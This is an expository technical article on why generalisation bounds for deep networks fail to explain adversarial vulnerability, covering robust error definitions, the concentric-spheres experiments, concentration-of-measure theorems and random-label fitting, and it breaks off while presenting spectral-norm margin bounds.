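# Generalisation bounds and adversarial vulnerability in deep networks: what the bounds leave out and what a theory of robustness would have to measure

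## What a generalisation bound promises and what an adversarial example is

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when a rule learned from a finite set of examples will also work on new ones. Its best-known result is the generalisation bound, a theorem that limits how much worse a trained classifier can do on new inputs than on its training examples. Much recent work in the field concerns deep neural networks, which are functions built from many layers of simple operations, with millions or billions of adjustable weights. These networks often do very well on new inputs, but a very small, carefully chosen change to almost any input can make an accurate network err. An input changed in this way is called an adversarial example, and a network that resists such changes is called robust.

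High accuracy and extreme fragility sit together in one network. Whether there is anything paradoxical in that depends on what exactly a bound limits.

### Errors on the training set and on fresh inputs

The usual set-up starts from a data distribution $D$, the source of labelled examples $(x, y)$, where $x$ might be an image and $y$ its correct label. A training set consists of $n$ independent draws from $D$, and a learning algorithm turns it into a classifier $h$. The test error, or standard error, of $h$ is the probability that it gets a fresh draw wrong:

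$$R(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x) \neq y].$$

Since $D$ is unknown, people estimate $R(h)$ on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. This estimate is called the test error. The training error $\hat R(h)$ is the fraction of training examples that $h$ gets wrong, and the generalisation gap is the difference $R(h) - \hat R(h)$. A classifier that memorises its training set has zero training error but can have a large generalisation gap.

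A typical generalisation bound has this form. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set,

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + B(\text{complexity}, n, \delta),$$

where $B$ shrinks as $n$ grows. Many bounds hold for every classifier in a class at once, a property called uniform convergence. They need it because the algorithm chooses $h$ after looking at the data, and could otherwise choose one that fits the sample by luck.

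Bounds differ mostly in how they measure complexity. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how closely the class can match random labels on the sample. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a probability distribution over classifiers, and they grow with its divergence from a distribution that the analyst chose before seeing the data.

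Linear classifiers show how such terms work. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, consider data with $p$ coordinates that a flat boundary separates perfectly. The VC dimension is then $p$, and the gap is at most about $p/n$, up to logarithmic factors. This bound explains good performance only when $n$ is much larger than $p$. A second analysis uses the margin instead of $p$. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest data point, relative to the spread of the data. Distance therefore appears on the right-hand side of some bounds, as a reason for errors to be rare, but the left-hand side is still a probability of error.

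### What 10,000 held-out images guarantee

The simplest guarantee needs no complexity term at all. Take a finished network and run it on $N$ fresh images. Nothing about the network depends on those images, so each one is an independent trial with the same chance of error, like a toss of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, then limits the chance that the measured error rate $\hat R_N$ lies far from the true one:

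$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat R_N - R| \ge t\,\big] \le 2e^{-2Nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and $N$ to 10,000 gives $t = \sqrt{\ln 40 / 20000} \approx 0.0136$. Ten thousand held-out images therefore determine the true test error to within about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. If the network misclassifies 200 of them, its true test error lies between roughly 0.6% and 3.4%. The calculation does not depend on the number of pixels or weights.

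A sharper rule applies when there are no errors. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of $N$ correct answers in a row is $(1-p)^N$, or about $e^{-pN}$. This falls to 5% when $pN = \ln 20 \approx 3$. So if all $N$ answers are correct, the true error rate is below about $3/N$ at 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three, and for 10,000 images it gives 0.03%.

A test-set guarantee does little to explain why deep learning works. Dziugaite and colleagues call it "essentially silent", since it takes the weights and the data as given and accounts for neither. It does provide a numerical bound on the error rate that is hard to beat, whereas most bounds computed from training data alone are vacuous for real networks because the limit they set is above 100%. Even if theory supplied a bound as tight as the test-set one for every network, so that we knew the test error to within a percentage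 point or so, adversarial examples would be just as puzzling, because they turned up in networks whose low test error nobody doubted.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, set out to find the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer. For an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label $l$, they posed the problem

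$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

An exact solution is impractical to compute for a deep network, so they approximated it. They used a standard optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the network's loss on the label $l$, and searched over the weight for the smallest change that made the network output $l$.

Their strongest evidence comes from MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. One small network, trained on half of the training images, had 0% training error and 2% test error. Deliberately chosen changes with an average size of 0.062 per pixel (root mean square) raised its test error to 100%, while random noise of nearly the same size, 0.06, left it at 2.2%. They also added noise so heavy that a person can hardly read the digits, and about half of the answers were still right. On AlexNet,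 a much larger network for photographs, invisible changes averaging about 0.0065 per pixel were enough to cause errors.

Overfitting to the accidents of one training sample cannot easily explain adversarial examples, because two networks with no training image in common shared a good part of their weakness. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same shape, each on a different half of the data, and tested the second on images altered to fool the first. At their original size, the alterations fooled the second network only 5.9% of the time. Scaled up to 0.1 per pixel, they fooled it 43% of the time, against 2.7% for random noise of that size.

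In their comparison of MNIST models, the one that needed the largest changes, 0.14 per pixel on average, was a heavily constrained linear classifier with a test error of 20%. The two networks with the lowest test errors, 1.54% and 1.64%, needed changes of only 0.065 and 0.058. Ranking models by test error can therefore give a very different order from ranking them by resistance to chosen changes. The comparison does not establish a general law, because it covers only six small models on one easy dataset and the optimiser may have missed smaller changes.

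*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) traces research on deliberately evading classifiers back to at least 2005. The new finding in 2013 was that an imperceptible change could fool a state-of-the-art network. Researchers are still looking for an explanation, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with the 2013 observation as the thing to explain.

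### Threat models, robust error and adversarial distance

Any statement about robustness needs a threat model, which is the set of changes the adversary may make. The most common choice allows every change of length at most $\epsilon$ in some norm. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an $\ell_\infty$ limit lets the adversary change every pixel at once by up to $\epsilon$. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST. That is a quarter of the range from black to white, but each pixel of a digit is essentially ink or no ink, and people read the altered images without difficulty.

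Given a threat model, the robust error is the probability that some allowed change makes the classifier err:

$$R_\epsilon(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\exists\, x' : \|x'-x\| \le \epsilon,\; h(x') \neq y\big].$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ this is the standard error, and it can only grow from there. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split it into two parts. An input counts towards the robust error either because the classifier already gets it wrong, or because the classifier gets it right but an allowed change carries it across the decision boundary, the surface where the answer switches. Hence

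$$R_\epsilon(h) = R(h) + \Pr[\,h(x) = y \text{ and an error lies within } \epsilon \text{ of } x\,].$$

They call the last term the boundary error. For the MNIST network with 2% test error, take $\epsilon$ at least as large as the biggest change the attack needed. The robust error is then 100% on the test images, of which the standard error supplies 2 points and the boundary error 98. An ordinary generalisation bound applies to the 2. (Theorists have also bounded the robust error directly, with more difficulty.)

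The error set of $h$ is the set of inputs it gets wrong, and the adversarial distance of $x$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest point of that set. If the right answer stays the same within $\epsilon$ of each input, the robust error at $\epsilon$ is the share of inputs whose adversarial distance is at most $\epsilon$. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) describe two common ways to report robustness, the accuracy under the worst allowed change and the average distance to the decision boundary. Only the first depends on a choice of $\epsilon$.

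Robust error and adversarial distance are both hard to measure. A successful attack shows that an error lies at least as close as the one it found, but a failed attack doesn't rule out a nearby error, since a better optimiser might have found one. Attacks therefore underestimate robust error and overestimate adversarial distance, both by unknown amounts.

### When the right answer changes too

An adversary allowed to change an image enough can turn a 3 into an actual 8, and a classifier that then answers "8" is correct. Researchers handle this case in different ways, and *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that no definition of adversarial risk is universally accepted. Diochnos and colleagues sort the main definitions by whether they compare the classifier's answer on the changed input, $h(x')$, with the correct label of the changed input, the correct label of the original input,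 or the classifier's answer on the original input. All three agree if the classifier was right about the original input and the correct label stays the same within the allowed changes.

The two definitions of error can disagree badly when an allowed change to the input can alter its correct label. Zhang and colleagues give an example on the interval $[0,1]$ where the correct label alternates between strips of width $\epsilon$. A perfect classifier has a standard error of 0 but, by the formula above, a robust error of 100%, because an allowed change can always move the input into a strip with the opposite label. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere has a standard error and a robust error of 50%. If an error instead means a wrong label for the changed input, the perfect classifier has an empty error set and its robust error is 0.

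The disagreement can also run the other way. Diochnos and colleagues study rules on strings of random bits that output "yes" only if every bit on some list is 1. Suppose the true list has 5 bits and the learned list has 100. The learned rule nearly always outputs "no", and by their formula it takes about 50 bit flips on average to change that output, which looks like excellent robustness. But an adversary needs at most 6 flips to cause an error, because setting the 5 bits on the true list to 1 makes the correct answer "yes" while the learned rule still outputs "no". Image classifiers can fail in the same way. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes an attack on MNIST models that changes which digit an image shows without changing the model's output. The attack could reduce the accuracy of models defended against norm-bounded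 changes to that of random guessing.

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) corrects the definition by counting a change as adversarial only if the classifier was right before it and a reference classifier, such as a human, gives the same label before and after. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also requires that the true label stay the same. Suggala and colleagues prove that, under their corrected definition, accuracy and robustness do not conflict in principle if the reference classifier has the lowest possible test error. The choice of definition hardly matters for changes as small as those of 2013, because no person would relabel the images.

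### A limit on size, with no limit on location

If $E$ is the error set and $E_\epsilon$ is the set of all points within $\epsilon$ of it, then the test error is the probability of $E$ and the robust error is the probability of $E_\epsilon$. A generalisation bound limits the test error, but this does not in general give a useful limit on the robust error, because the probability of a set does not determine where the set lies.

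Suppose two classifiers take inputs distributed uniformly on $[0,1]$. Classifier A errs on a hundred intervals, each one millionth wide, centred at 0.005, 0.015, 0.025 and so on up to 0.995. Classifier B errs on a single interval of width 0.0001 at the left edge. Both error sets have a total length of 0.0001, so the classifiers have the same error rate.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
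| Test error | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Share of inputs within 0.005 of an error | 100% | about 0.5% |
| Average adversarial distance | about 0.0025 | about 0.5 |

On 10,000 fresh inputs, each classifier makes one error on average and has about a 37% chance of making none. Counting errors cannot distinguish them, however large the sample. Any bound on the test error that holds for A also holds for B, but their average distances to an error differ by a factor of 200.

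The number of intervals need not be one hundred. With $k$ evenly spaced intervals of width $0.0001/k$, the test error stays at 0.0001 and no input is farther than $1/(2k)$ from an error, so raising $k$ brings errors as close to every input as one likes. Tightening the bound does not help, because the construction works for any test error above zero. In the limiting case, a classifier that errs only on the rational numbers has a test error of exactly 0, yet every input has errors arbitrarily close to it. Szegedy and colleagues made the same comparison in 2013. They suggested, as a possible explanation, that adversarial inputs might be extremely improbable, and so almost never appear in a test set, yet dense like the rationals, and so lie near virtually every test case. They said that they did not know how often such inputs occur.

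Theorists have since proved versions of this point for less artificial data. Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, credits Elvis Dohmatob with showing that, for a broad family of distributions, high test accuracy does not rule out adversarial examples. With real images, a further difficulty is that the data source may practically never produce the altered photographs, in which case errors on them add nothing to the test error, however many there are.

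The 2013 suggestion was that adversarial examples are rare but densely scattered, like the rational numbers. The first half has held up better than the second. Goodfellow and colleagues moved inputs step by step along a single chosen direction and found wrong answers over long, unbroken stretches rather than in small scattered pockets. Their simplest case is a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s. Its decision boundary is a single flat surface, yet letting each pixel change by up to 0.25 raises its test error from 1.6% to 99%.

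A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values. If an adversary moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, the sum shifts by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of a weight. If the signs are random, most of the shifts cancel, and for weights of similar magnitude the sum typically moves by only about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the adversary's change moves the sum about 28 times as far as random noise of the same size per pixel. In one dimension the ratio is 1, which is why classifier A had to scatter its errors so finely to have one near every input.

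## Two concentric spheres: no errors in 20 million samples, errors close to typical points

In high dimensions an error set can be in one piece and still lie near almost every point. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a classification task simple enough to prove this, and trained networks on it. (Other researchers later reused the task to test generalisation bounds.)

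### A search that stays on the sphere

The task is to tell which of two spherical surfaces a point lies on. Both are centred at the origin of 500-dimensional space. The inner one has radius 1, the outer one has radius 1.3, and each supplies half of the data. To sample a point, one draws 500 independent numbers from a normal distribution and rescales the resulting vector to length 1 or 1.3. Comparing a point's distance from the origin with 1.15 classifies every point correctly.

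The data distribution is known exactly here, unlike that of photographs. The supply of fresh data is unlimited, and a point's length determines its correct label. The search for adversarial examples starts from a random point, takes small steps that raise the network's loss, rescales the point to its original length after every step, and stops at the first error. Rescaling keeps the point on its sphere, so its correct label never changes, and the data source is just as likely to produce points around the error as points around the start.

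Gilmer and colleagues first trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units on 50 million points. (A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.) They then tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere and found no errors. By the rule of three, the true error rate is below 1.5 in 10 million at 95% confidence.

The search still found errors, at a mean distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. Two random points on this sphere are typically about 1.41 apart. The closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart, about seven times the mean distance to an error.

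Flat slices through the 500-dimensional space help explain how errors can be both close to typical points and rare. In a slice along random directions, the network's decision boundary is almost a perfect circle between the two spheres. In a slice that contains a badly misclassified point, the boundary is heavily warped, and the network confidently assigns some points of length greater than 2 to the inner sphere. In one slice, spanned by two such directions, the network misclassifies the entire circle where the slice meets the outer sphere. Random samples almost never land in the region around that circle because it takes up so little of the sphere.

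With fewer than 100 dimensions, the search stopped finding errors after enough training, though this does not prove that there were none. The mean distance levelled off at about 0.7 in 100 dimensions and about 0.18 in 500.

### Reading errors off an ellipsoid

A ReLU network builds its boundary from flat pieces, which is an awkward way to approximate a sphere, so one might blame the architecture. Gilmer and colleagues therefore also trained a network that suits the task. It has one hidden layer, whose units square their inputs, and after a rotation of the coordinates its decision boundary is

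$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1.$$

The decision boundary is an ellipsoid that extends $1/\sqrt{\alpha_i}$ from the origin along axis $i$. It separates the two spheres perfectly if and only if each length lies between 1 and 1.3, so every $\alpha_i$ has to lie between $1/1.69 \approx 0.592$ and 1. If a coefficient is above 1, the ellipsoid cuts into the inner sphere, and if one is below 0.592, it sticks out through the outer sphere. Checking the coefficients is therefore enough to tell whether the network makes any errors, without searching for them.

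The quadratic network trained on 50 million points ended with all 500 coefficients in the right range and had no adversarial examples. When trained on one million points, it again made no errors on 20 million fresh points, but most of its coefficients were wrong. The paper's main text gives 325 wrong coefficients out of 500 and an estimated error rate of about $10^{-20}$, but the caption of the figure that plots the coefficients gives 394 and $10^{-11}$, and a later passage agrees with the caption. The numbers may come from two different training runs. Both error rates are too low for any feasible test set to reveal the network's errors.

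This is possible because errors in the coefficients can cancel out. On the inner sphere the squares $z_i^2$ add up to 1, so the network's sum is a weighted average of the coefficients. At a random point in 500 dimensions, the weight is spread over many coordinates, so the sum is close to the plain average. If that average is about 0.8, the network is right almost everywhere, even if individual coefficients are wrong.

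As an extreme case, suppose 250 coefficients equal 1.1 and the other 250 equal 0.49, so all of them are out of range. Their average is 0.795, and the normal approximation that Gilmer and colleagues use gives an error rate below $10^{-18}$ on each sphere. At a typical point of the inner sphere, the first 250 coordinates carry half of the squared length. An adversary can cause an error by raising that share to 84%, which takes a move of only about 0.37.

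In 2,000 dimensions, a network using a rule of this kind can ignore 62% of the input coordinates and still reach an estimated error rate of $10^{-14}$. Very low test error is therefore weak evidence that a network has found the right rule.

Gilmer and colleagues also started a training run from a perfect solution, with every coefficient in range. The network initially gave the label "outer" a probability of 0.16% for inner points and 99.94% for outer points. Further training lowered the average loss on fresh data, but the worst-case loss rose quickly, and adversarial examples had appeared after 1,000 steps. Because the training objective is an average over samples, it falls when the network becomes more confident at typical points and hardly changes when errors appear in a region that samples almost never reach. Errors can still be avoided, since training with the same kind of loss on 50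 million points led to a perfect solution.

### Why every error set on the sphere is close to most points

Gilmer and colleagues explain the short distances with an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how compact a set of a given size can be. The best-known example is that a circle has the shortest border of any flat shape with the same area. On a sphere, the corresponding shape is a cap, the part a flat cut slices off. Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman proved in 1977 that, of all sets with a given probability, a cap is on average farthest from a random point. An upper limit on the average distance to a cap therefore applies to every error set of the same probability.

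The distance to a cap is easy to estimate. Take a cap on the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions and choose the coordinates so that its pole lies along the first axis. The cap then consists of all points with

$$x_1 > t/\sqrt{n}$$

for some number $t$. The squares of the $n$ coordinates add up to 1, so each is $1/n$ on average, and for large $n$ a single coordinate is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$. The probability of the cap is therefore about $1 - \Phi(t)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. If the network's error rate on the inner sphere is $\mu$, then $t = \Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$.

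Almost all points have a first coordinate within a few multiples of $1/\sqrt n$ of zero. An average point therefore has to climb a height of about $t/\sqrt n$ to reach the cap, and over such short stretches near the equator the height is almost the same as the distance. Writing $d$ for the mean adversarial distance, this gives

$$d \;\lesssim\; \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n}.$$

The formal theorem does not specify the constant. The proof sketch in the paper's appendix includes an extra factor of $\sqrt 2$, but the curve that Gilmer and colleagues compare with their networks does not, and the argument about heights supports omitting it.

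For $n = 500$ the square root is about 22.4, and the limits are as follows.

| Error rate on the inner sphere | Normal quantile | Largest possible mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.10 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 3.72 | 0.17 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 5.20 | 0.23 |
| $10^{-11}$ | 6.71 | 0.30 |
| $10^{-20}$ | 9.26 | 0.41 |

On an ordinary globe of radius 1, a cap with 1% of the area is about 1.2 away from an average point. In 500 dimensions, that distance is 0.10. It grows very slowly as the error rate falls. Doubling it from 0.10 requires the error rate to fall from 1% to about 1.6 in a million, a factor of roughly 6,000.

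Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks to see how close their mean distance to an error came to the theoretical maximum. They used three architectures, five training set sizes and four random starts for each combination. The smallest architecture was a quadratic network and the largest was an eight-layer ReLU network with 29 million parameters. Wherever a million samples were enough to measure the error rate, the mean distance was close to the maximum. In a way, this is a surprisingly good result for the networks, because errors with that total probability can't be much farther away on average.

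The first ReLU network seems to have done less well. It made no errors on 10 million points from the inner sphere, so its error rate there was below about $3 \times 10^{-7}$. That would allow a mean distance of at least 0.22, but the measured distance was 0.18. A cap at that distance would have a probability of about 3 in 100,000, roughly a hundred times the highest error rate compatible with the test.

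### A ceiling with no floor

For a given error rate, the theorem sets an upper limit on robustness. A generalisation bound sets an upper limit on the error rate, so combining the two does not guarantee robustness. To conclude anything about robustness from the theorem, one would need a lower limit on the error rate, and the conclusion would be that robustness cannot exceed a certain level. A low error rate allows a large distance to the nearest error but does not ensure it, since the errors may be scattered as finely as those of classifier A.

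Gilmer and colleagues also looked at real images, from MNIST, using sets that a single flat cut separates from the rest. A cut across the direction in which the images vary most gave a set with 1% of the probability, at a mean distance of 6.59 from the other images. A cut across a direction in which they hardly vary gave a set with only 0.01% of the probability, but it was almost eighty times closer, at a mean distance of 0.084.

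Gilmer and colleagues conclude that, for the spheres, explaining why networks are vulnerable reduces to explaining why they make any errors at all. This is right in the sense that any network that misclassifies a fixed share of the sphere must have errors close to typical points. But the errors are still hard to explain when a perfect solution exists and training can move away from it.

### From spheres to other distributions

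Nothing in the argument depends on spheres as such. It needs concentration of measure, the property that any set of noticeable probability has nearly all of the remaining probability within a short distance. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, express it with a concentration function. For a data distribution $D$, it gives the smallest probability that a set $E$ can have after it has expanded by $\epsilon$ in every direction, if its probability was at least $\mu$ to begin with:

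$$h(\mu, \epsilon) = \inf_{E} \{ \Pr_D[E_\epsilon] : \Pr_D[E] \ge \mu \}.$$

If an error means a wrong label for the changed input, then any classifier with test error $\mu$ has robust error of at least $h(\mu,\epsilon)$, because its error set is one of the sets over which the infimum defining $h$ is taken. The hard part is finding $h$ for a given distribution.

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, proved a limit for a broad family of distributions that includes Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres. The condition is a property called Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality, which the inputs of each class have to satisfy with some noise level $\sigma$. For a Gaussian, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation in the direction of greatest spread. If the classifier's error rate on the class is $\mu$, the mean distance to an error is at most

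$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{2\ln(1/\mu)} + \sqrt{\pi/2}\right).$$

At an error rate of 1% this is about $4.3\,\sigma$. An adversary who can change all $p$ features can spread the change over them, so the change per feature shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt p$. Compared with the length of a typical input, $4.3\,\sigma$ is tiny if the class varies about equally in thousands of directions, but not if most of the variation lies in a few.

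Other theorems do without test error altogether. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a generator produces each image from $d$ independent standard normal numbers, and that a change in those numbers changes the image by at most $L$ times as much. For Gaussian distributions, sets with a flat border play the part of caps. If a set has probability $\Phi(a)$, then the points within $\eta$ of it have a probability of at least $\Phi(a+\eta)$. (The same inequality also applies to random noise around a single image.)

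Suppose that a classifier assigns no single class to more than half of all images. For each class, at least half of all images then fall outside it, and by the inequality most other images lie close to them. Fawzi and colleagues calculate that a change of length $2L$ is enough to alter the classification of more than 80% of images. If a typical image has length about $\sqrt d$, then with $L = 1$ and $d = 10{,}000$ this is a change of length 2 to an image of length 100.

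The result also applies to perfect classifiers, because it concerns any change of answer, whether or not the new answer is wrong. If a perfect classifier changes its answer on an image that the generator can produce, the right answer must have changed too. The result would also apply to people, so, as Fawzi and colleagues point out, if human vision resists small changes, no smooth generator with a high-dimensional input can produce the distribution of natural images. One can therefore read the theorem as evidence that photographs do not come from such a generator.

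They also prove that if two classifiers have low error rates, most images have a small adversarial perturbation that changes both classifiers' answers. This only partly explains why Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that images altered to fool one network often fool another. The theorem shows that a shared perturbation exists, but they had chosen theirs against the first network alone.

Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, distinguishes limits that follow from non-zero test error from limits that hold for every classifier. He derives limits of the second kind using optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. Suppose two classes are equally common, and pair each point in one with a point in the other. If two paired points lie within $\epsilon$, an adversary can replace either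 with the other, so the classifier must get at least one wrong. If every pair is this close, no classifier can have a robust error below 50%.

On the concentric spheres, each inner point can be paired with the outer point directly above it, 0.3 away, so no classifier beats guessing against changes of 0.3. But the rule that compares a point's distance from the centre with 1.15 withstands every change shorter than 0.15. Bounds of this type cannot explain errors found by a search that never leaves the sphere, as in the experiments of Gilmer and colleagues, and those errors are avoidable in principle.

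### Do real images concentrate?

The weak point of all these theorems is their assumption about the data, which Gilmer and colleagues were the first to test. Their 1% set on MNIST has a mean distance of 6.59, so no theorem can prove that a classifier with 1% error must have errors closer than that on average. They also trained an ordinary convolutional network, which had an error rate of 0.7% and a mean distance of 1.3. A network that Madry and colleagues had trained on deliberately perturbed images had twice the error rate, 1.4%, but an estimated mean distance of 5.0. Some of that gap in distance may be due to attacks that failed to find the nearest error, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that test error determines robustness on MNIST.

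The limits that Fawzi and colleagues calculated are also far above what networks achieve, so they hold for the networks but do not explain their behaviour. The team trained a generator on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and measured how large a change was enough to fool a classifier on a quarter of the images. Their theorem puts this at no more than 10% of the length of an image. The measured figure was 0.02% for a standard network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one, which was trained on images perturbed to raise its loss. Adversarial training therefore made the network ten times as robust, but its error rate rose from 3.9% to 16.0%, and the limit was still fifty times higher than the measured figure. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the limit was 36% and the measured figures lay between 0.4% and 1.4%.

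To estimate the concentration function of real datasets directly, Mahloujifar and colleagues looked for a set with a prescribed probability that grows as little as possible when the set expands by $\epsilon$. No computer can try every possible set, so they searched a restricted family. For changes limited in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, each set in the family was everything outside a limited number of boxes. The restriction also lets them reliably estimate the probabilities of both the original and the expanded sets from a sample. They could not use sets defined by neural networks because they knew of no suitable uniform convergence result for the expanded versions.

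In most settings, Mahloujifar and colleagues found sets that grow far less than the error sets of the best robustly trained networks, and they concluded that concentration is not the only reason for vulnerability. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) strengthened the case by using sets with a flat border. For changes of at most 8/255 per colour value on CIFAR-10, the best earlier set would give a robust error of 18.1%, while the new one would give 6.3% under the same requirement on test error. Almost all of the 6.3% is test error that the requirement imposes, so concentration adds very little.

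These sets are only hypothetical error sets. Building a classifier that errs on exactly such a set would require knowing the correct labels everywhere else, and no one has shown that a learning algorithm could find such a classifier. The estimates therefore rule out the explanation that the distribution of images forces every imperfect classifier to be fragile. They leave open whether trained classifiers must be fragile for some other reason. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that the labels matter too, whereas the concentration function depends only on the inputs. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) also makes the answer depend on how the data concentrate.

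### Adversarial errors far from the true boundary

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, raise a different difficulty. With images, the errors that the search finds may be largely unrelated to those that a test set would eventually hit, whereas on the spheres both belong to the same set.

Kindermans and Staats trained a standard image network to decide whether the single curve in a 60-by-60-pixel drawing crosses itself. A program draws each curve from a list of numbers, the latent code, and computes the correct label. One can therefore estimate how far a drawing is from the true boundary between the classes by changing its code in small steps until the label flips. The network was trained on 66 million drawings and reached 98.75% accuracy.

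The network's test errors were mostly on hard cases. Of all drawings, 6% lay within the smallest measured distance from the true boundary, compared with 53% of the misclassified ones. Adversarial pixel changes that are very hard to see reduced accuracy to 12.86%. The resulting errors occurred at about the same distances from the true boundary as drawings in general, often on easy cases such as curves that obviously cross themselves.

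When the attack could change only the latent code, so that every altered image was still a drawing the program could produce, accuracy never fell below 94.8%. The remaining errors were closer to the true boundary than typical drawings are, but farther from it than ordinary test errors. This is roughly the pattern expected from an isoperimetric argument, but it accounts for only a small part of the damage the pixel attack did.

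The spheres could not have shown this, because each is a 499-dimensional surface in a 500-dimensional space, and a point leaves the data only if its length changes. A drawing has 3,600 pixels but depends on only 200 numbers, the coordinates of 100 points along the curve, so nearly every direction in pixel space leads to images that the program never draws. Errors on such images add nothing to the test error, so a theorem that starts from the test error cannot limit how close those errors are to the program's drawings.

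Drawings of curves are much simpler than photographs, and perfectly clean labels also helped. Kindermans and Staats expect that networks trained on a larger and cleaner collection of photographs would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples. When they doubled the resolution of the drawings, test accuracy rose to 99.59% and attacks on the latent code became even less effective, but the network became more vulnerable to changes in the pixels.

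## Bounds that grow as the test error falls

A low test error does not determine how far an input is from the nearest error. For deep networks, most generalisation bounds also fail to solve the easier problem of explaining why the test error is low, and some of them grow as it falls.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with one drawn at random from the ten classes. With unchanged settings, a network with 1.6 million weights learned the random labels of all 50,000 training images. They had expected training to fail or at least slow down a lot, because nothing in the random labels can help with new images. The network's test accuracy was 9.8%, about the level of guessing. Trained on the true labels, the same network reached 100% on the training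 images and 86% on the test images. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95% of the random labels.

This limits how tight many bounds can be. A bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of training examples has the same value for random labels as for the true labels. It must be at least 90 percentage points to cover the generalisation gap for random labels, although the gap for the true labels is 14 points.

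Rademacher complexity is the clearest case, because its definition is close to a description of the experiment. For a class $\mathcal H$ of classifiers with outputs $\pm 1$, it is

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal H) = \mathbb E_\sigma\left[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i h(x_i)\right],$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are random signs. If some network in the class matches any choice of signs, the complexity is 1, its largest possible value, and the bound is useless. Zhang and colleagues argue that the VC dimension fails for a similar reason.

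*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) disputes the reply that training only ever reaches a small, simple part of the class. A simple class could not have fitted the random labels, so the training error would have been high. Regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage overfitting, doesn't explain much either. Removing both random cropping of the images and the penalty on large weights lowered test accuracy on the true labels only from 89% to 86%.

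### Bounds built from the trained weights

A network that fits random labels may end up with different weights from one that fits true labels, so a bound computed from the trained weights could be large for the first and small for the second. Bartlett, Neyshabur and their colleagues published the best-known bounds of this kind in 2017 and 2018.

These bounds use a margin measured in the network's outputs: the output for the correct class minus the highest output for any other class. They also use the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The last ingredient is the distance from initialisation, or how far training has moved the weights from their random starting values. For a network $f$ with $L$ layers of width $q$ and inputs of length at most $B$, the version by Neyshabur and colleagues is, up to logarithmic factors,

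$$R(f) \le \hat R_\gamma(f) + O\left(\frac{B L\sqrt q}{\gamma\sqrt n}\,\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W_i\|_2\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{\|W_i-Z_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2}}\right).$$

Here $\hat R_\gamma$ is the share of training examples with a margin of at most $\gamma$, and $W_i$ and $Z_i$ are the trained and initial weights of layer $i$. The subscript 2 denotes the spectral norm, and $F$ denotes the square root of the sum of squared entries.

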